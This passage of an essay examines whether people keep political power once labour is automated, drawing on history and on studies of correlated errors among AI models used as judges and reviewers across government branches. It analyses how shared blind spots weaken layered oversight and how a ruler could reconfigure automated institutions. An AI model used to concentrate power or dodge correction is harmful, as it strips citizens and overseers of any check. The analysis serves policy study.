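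Military service may have had a clearer effect on what governments did for people who could already vote. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments imposed heavy taxes on the rich mainly when they were conscripting large armies for a major war. Neither democracy nor rising inequality had the same effect. They argue that people thought it unfair for the rich to keep their money while the poor risked their lives.

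The decline of mass armies is more relevant to automation. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made huge armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country then took away anyone's vote. Top tax rates fell a long way in both. That fits the idea that governments do less for people they need less, but the tax cuts had other causes too, and both governments still relied on their people's work.

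Carvalho mentions a group that did lose its status, Japan's samurai. They were superb swordsmen but no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Within a few years of introducing conscription, the government stopped their stipends and banned them from wearing swords in public. Some of them rebelled in 1877, but by then they had lost most of their leverage, and the conscript army defeated them. Not all samurai did badly, since former samurai ran the new government.

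### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Even a government that needs no taxes has needed people to put down revolts. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns tend to attract more people, including relatives and neighbours of the police. Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders.

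Some of this effect may be reverse causation, since soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that is already losing. But it is hard to explain the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 without the soldiers. He had plenty of oil money and had spent much of it on his armed forces, but he still depended on oil workers and soldiers, both of whom machines could have replaced. The oil workers went on strike, which cut off the money, and the army eventually declared itself neutral.

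Governments can also find soldiers who will obey. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government imprisoned him and sent the troops under other commanders. Bahrain's rulers had recruited many of their police and soldiers from abroad, and during the 2011 uprising they also called in forces from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The uprising failed. In Egypt a few weeks earlier, the army had said it would not fire on the crowds, and President Mubarak lost power.

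Bahrain is a reasonable preview of what automation might do, though two countries are too few to settle the matter. Its rulers still relied on human soldiers, but enough of them had weak ties to the protesters to reduce the risk that they would refuse orders. Nonviolent movements have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth later calculated that fewer than 34% of them succeeded in the 2010s, before any government had robot police in large numbers.

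*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure, because they will face software they can't fully control and a growing number of redundant and resentful citizens. The worry about software is fair, but the threat from citizens depends on what they can do. Resentful people are much less dangerous to a government that doesn't rely on their relatives to guard it.

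### Pensioners

Pensioners are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that people have to be useful to have power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* calls older people the most powerful group in every Western country. From 2016 to 2020, Britain froze most working-age benefits, including those paid to many people with jobs, while the state pension continued to rise.

So being useful at work doesn't explain who got the money. Pensioners are numerous and more likely to vote than the young. This is decent evidence that votes can influence a government even when it doesn't need the voters' work, and the gloomier writers usually don't take it seriously enough.

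But the state does need the work of pensioners' children, who would have to support their parents if pensions stopped, and of younger people who expect to draw a pension one day. When the French government raised the retirement age in 2023, workers went on strike. People on unemployment benefit can vote too, but there are fewer of them, and most voters don't expect to claim it themselves. That may be why the Australian government could pursue claimants for false debts for four years.

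Enforcing an election result also takes workers. A president who loses has to leave because officials, police and soldiers start taking orders from his successor. If he refused, retired people could protest, but they would depend on those officials and soldiers to remove him. In a fully automated state, nearly everyone would be in the position of those retired people. They could outvote anyone, but they would still need something to make the loser leave, such as machines that reliably obeyed the lawful winner.

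### A power to destroy

Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about keeping democracy after labour loses its value. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may make destruction easier for ordinary people, for instance by helping them engineer a virus. Today, a worker who threatened to release one unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year would go to prison, but Trammell and Patel attribute that to politics rather than technology. They suggest that, with some imagination, a society could share out enough of this power to give everyone a say, though preferably not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get through work and now get at the gym.

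Comparing a virus to a strike makes the idea sound safer than it is. A strike requires thousands of people to agree, so it usually expresses a widely shared complaint, and it ends when they go back to work. But one person could release a virus, and if one in a million were willing to, a country of 50 million would have 50 such people. The government would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and most citizens would probably support it. People might end up with less freedom than if they had no such power.

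A power to stop things would be less dangerous than a power to destroy them. One proposal would give every citizen a digital key and build machines that run only while, say, 75% of people leave their permission in place. People without jobs could then stop the machines by withdrawing permission, much as workers can stop production by striking. But someone would have to count the keys and build and maintain the locks, and a ruler who controlled the factories could order machines without locks.

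### Shares instead of work

Trammell and Patel's more practical suggestion is to spread capital widely, through high taxes on large fortunes and inheritances and perhaps a grant of capital to every baby. They think redistributing income isn't enough, because only redistributing capital would keep real power spread among many people. This might be easier than it is today in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

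The tax would have to be permanent. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and even if everyone started with equal capital, people who saved more would gradually end up with more. Kulveit's objection to Davidson's similar plan therefore applies to spreading capital too, since people would depend on the state to keep doing it.

Owners also need a way to use their capital as leverage. Tilly's merchants had leverage because they could take their money elsewhere. Shareholders might too, if they could move their investments out of a country that mistreated them. But the same mobility makes capital hard to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all her new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, she would have twice as much there as in the other after roughly a decade. At 100%, which they think full automation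 might make possible, this would take a year at most. They hope for international agreement on taxes but expect it to be very difficult.

A small shareholder who can't move her money is in a weaker position, because owning a thousandth of a robot factory doesn't let her stop it from working.

### How far the past is a guide

No ruler in these cases could do without people altogether. The Saudi king needs foreign workers, engineers, guards and customers for his oil. Bahrain's rulers needed soldiers, though they recruited some abroad. The samurai come closest to being a group that a state stopped needing, but Japan's government could dispense with them only because it could replace them with peasants.

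Extending the trend from the oil states in a straight line would be a mistake. In Ross's results, each extra barrel does less harm to democracy in a country that already exports a lot, so the effect might level off. It might also change suddenly once a ruler no longer needs even a few thousand loyal guards. No statistical study could detect that change, because no state has reached that point.

Another difference from oil is that AI could do the work of a ruler's officials and soldiers as well as bring in money. Oil gives him only money, and he has to spend much of it paying those people to stay loyal. They can ask for more, or defect to somebody who offers it. The oil evidence may therefore understate the danger in a dictatorship.

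The record is more reassuring for established democracies. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, as Britain and the United States did after they ended conscription. But all three governments still needed their people in other ways, so these cases don't show whether voters could remove a government that no longer needed anyone to carry out its orders.

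## What changes when every branch is automated at once

Elections correct a government every few years, but most wrongful decisions never affect an election. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a woman's claim, a tribunal can reverse the refusal, and if the tribunal makes the same mistake, a court can correct it. When this works, it works because the people in each body know different things and answer to different bosses. A tribunal judge doesn't have to meet the benefits office's spending target, and she may hear the claimant explain herself. Automating only the benefits office would leave these checks in place, but if all three bodies were automated, their decisions could all come from the same source.

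### Three checks or one

Suppose the office's own reviewers, the tribunal and the court each miss 10% of wrongful decisions, and every wrongful decision goes before all three. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get through. If all three use one model and share all its blind spots, the tribunal and the court catch nothing that the reviewers missed, so 10% get through. For cases in between, let s be the share of cases in which the three bodies have the same blind spots, and m the proportion that each one misses. The proportion that passes all three is

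P = s m + (1 − s) m³

If half the blind spots are shared, this comes to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5%.

| Blind spots in common | Wrongful decisions that pass all three | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60 |
| Half | 5% | 505 |
| All | 10% | 1,000 |

In this illustrative example, an overlap of only 5% lets through six times as many wrongful decisions as no overlap. A better model might not make up for this. A single shared model would have to miss only one wrongful decision in a thousand to match three independent bodies that each miss one in ten.

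Institutions run by people aren't fully independent either. For years, Dutch judges agreed with the tax authority that parents had to repay their whole childcare benefit. Many people also never appeal, so no tribunal sees their cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that human institutions are inherently less likely to fail together. That is plausible, but it depends on how much AI systems' mistakes overlap.

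### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and lose it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiters, it could often hire their first choice, because the other firm may have hired somebody else. Under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither used it.

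The proof doesn't apply directly to courts, because they don't compete for candidates. But a tribunal choosing software faces a similar temptation to pick the model that does best in tests, which is probably the one the benefits office already uses.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) focuses on people whom every decision-maker turns down. Training systems on the same data reliably made this problem worse. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended largely on how developers adapted it.

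Using different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none.

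More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of examples, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much independent evidence as

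n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.56, so the three models were worth about 1.4. Buying from different companies made almost no difference, since leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three from Google.

Adding five smaller, less accurate models to six leading ones raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a more independent panel wasn't always more accurate. On the same examples, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68%.

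None of these tests involved real appeals, but the pattern appears in other work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. If a foreign ministry, an intelligence service and an army all relied on such forecasts, a president might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

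### The case that researchers exaggerate the danger

Models may err together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed earlier data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But researchers have to infer difficulty from which questions the models get wrong, so Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions were hard or the models all shared a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues used smaller models to estimate difficulty, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation between leading models on their main set of examples.

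When all three systems get a claimant's case wrong because it was hard, the claimant is no better off than if they had erred for another reason. But the reason matters when choosing a remedy, because a case that is hard for every language model may be easy for a person who can phone the claimant's doctor.

Raghavan, who helped to start this research, now thinks critics have overstated the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people share errors too, such as overrating attractive job applicants. They also argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

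These arguments are more convincing for jobs than for government. When a disabled man is wrongly refused a benefit, nobody else usually receives it instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would have a better chance of being hired when firms used different algorithms. Benefit claims, appeals and criminal verdicts are more like that arrangement than like competition for a fixed number of jobs.

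They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations, this did slightly better than having each firm use its own, though they doubt whether it would be practical. A combined system might well make fewer mistakes, but whoever controlled it would control the decisions of every branch that used it, and a simulation of hiring accuracy doesn't measure that.

### Whether institutions would make each other worse

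Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state might not keep each other in check if AI weakened people's influence over all of them, because influence between institutions can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Relying on one institution to rescue another can also backfire, which is their objection to having the state spread capital. Each institution also has its own reasons to automate, so none can be counted on to resist automation.

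That argument is about whole societies, but branches of government could also make each other worse in more ordinary ways. Robodebt's department started about 20,000 reviews a week. If 5% of the people reviewed under a similar scheme appealed, a tribunal would get 1,000 new cases a week, and if each judge could hear 20 a week, it would need 50 judges. A government might automate the tribunal instead. The tribunal's software might then learn from past decisions by the agency running the scheme, including the wrong ones, while the agency treated the tribunal's agreement as proof that those decisions were right. This sequence is hypothetical, but each step would look reasonable to the person taking it.

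The opposite view is that rival AI systems would check each other better than tired officials do. Software can read every file with the same care all day, and a supplier could make money by exposing a competitor's mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well three models could find errors that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning. The three models rarely all missed the same error, and the paper suggests that combining them could catch more than 98%. But the model with the highest detection rate also raised false alarms on 29.6% of sound examples, so an office that acted on every alarm would reopen many correct decisions.

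The models' mistakes overlapped much less in this study than in Hossain's, perhaps because a planted error is more clear-cut than a judgement about which answer is better. Rival systems may therefore be good at catching a wrong sum or a missing document, but worse at detecting when they all underestimate a certain kind of pain.

Some proposals would build the separation of powers into the machines. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that AI agents make the rules for an economy of agents and that other software carry them out, with each branch having access to different information. It keeps adjudication under human control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on James Madison, who helped design the American constitution, and would balance power among AI, people, states and companies. Madison expected officials to defend their own branch partly out of ambition. An automated court would resist the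 other branches only if somebody designed it to, and a president who could change the settings in every branch could remove that resistance without having to win over judges one by one. Systems built to refuse unlawful orders would help, as long as the president couldn't replace them.

So rival AI checkers would be a good addition to human institutions, and probably better than a caseworker who spends forty seconds on each file. But once they find a mistake, someone outside the system still has to hear about it and have the power to correct it.

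### Going back

A government that regrets automating one office can restaff it with people from elsewhere, such as retired assessors or tribunal staff who know the rules. If it automated every branch at about the same time, few such people would be available. The shortage could begin before the automation happened. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and employers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it. Few students would spend years training as tribunal judges if they expected those jobs to disappear.

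Courts would also find it harder to stop an unlawful system. A judge who knew that nobody could pay pensions by hand would hesitate to suspend the software that paid them, however strong the case against it.

Suppliers add to the difficulty. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI gets harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic work, and cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". A system that holds an agency's records, applies its rules and exchanges files with the police and the courts is much harder to replace than a single program.

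The rules themselves could be too complex for returning officials to apply by hand, even if the software can explain each decision in plain words. If a benefit depended on 300 pieces of information that the system weighed differently every week, a returning assessor couldn't work out a claim. An agency can test for this by giving a trained assessor the published rules and a file and seeing whether she can decide the claim in an afternoon.

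Indiana's experience shows how hard it can be to go back, although its system was much simpler than modern AI. In 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits through call centres, websites and scanned documents. About 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor, and families no longer had their own caseworker. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that the state refused a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. Omega Young, who missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, lost her Medicaid and won her appeal the day after she died.

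Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the project, cancelled the contract in 2009, after the state had paid IBM about $437 million. The state brought back local caseworkers but kept some of the technology. The state and IBM sued each other, and in 2019 the state's supreme court upheld a judgment that left IBM owing Indiana about $78 million, less than a fifth of what the state had paid. These figures don't include the harm the refusals did to families.

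Even so, Indiana had advantages that a fully automated state would lack. The new system had reached only 59 of the state's 92 counties, so staff in the others still worked the old way. Many former caseworkers were still doing related work for the contractor. Denmark had a harder time because its tax authority had cut debt-collection staff, expecting a new system, EFI, to do their work. The government shut EFI down in 2015 after lawyers found that it had collected debts unlawfully, and unpaid debts piled up while the authority tried to rebuild. Decisions can also get worse when people take over from software again, as in Flint, where people found far fewer defective pipes than the software had.

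### What each remedy would preserve

Reserving some posts for people would preserve judgement that is independent of the machines, and somebody who could refuse an order. There may also be a legal reason to do it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) questions whether a constitution that assumes human office-holders lets a government hand its core functions to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a country gives up by keeping them, the stronger the incentive to get around them. This is a serious objection to reserving every job in a tax authority, but less so to keeping a few thousand judges and inspectors with the power to suspend a system, since they would cost little compared with what automation might save.

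Giving different branches different suppliers would preserve bargaining power and limit the damage from one company's faulty update or hidden loyalty. Hossain's evidence suggests it would do much less to make the systems' judgements independent. A government could try to make them more independent by training the tribunal's system on different records from the office's. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so there may be room for real differences. But the paper is about the theoretical limits of avoiding shared errors, not a system that governments have tried. Before buying, a ministry could give both systems a thousand files with known answers and count how many they both got wrong.

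Fallback staff would preserve the skills needed to take the work back. If an office once employed 1,000 assessors, having people decide 5% of claims would take about 50. They couldn't run the whole office in an emergency, so the law should also say what happens in the meantime, for example that existing payments continue until a person has reviewed them. Drills would test the plan. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, some airport staff could write boarding passes by hand because a boarding pass is simple. Sahoo recommends protecting the budgets of institutions that prepare for slow or hidden problems, so that their money isn't spent on each visible crisis. His paper is speculative, but fallback staff would need this protection because they would look like a waste of money in years when nothing went wrong.

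If an automated system's authority expired unless a legislature renewed it, the legislature would keep the legal power to stop the system, and its supporters would have to argue for keeping it. Britain has long treated its army this way. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament still has to renew the law governing the armed forces every five years. That vote has become routine because nobody wants to leave the forces without a legal basis for discipline. A vote to renew an automated pension system would be just as routine if no one else could pay the pensions, so an expiry date is worth little without staff who can take over.

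A government could also deliberately leave some regions unautomated, as Indiana did by accident, for ten years or so. People there would wait longer for decisions and might reasonably resent it. But the country would keep trained staff and rules that a person can apply, and it could compare human and machine decisions before automating the rest.
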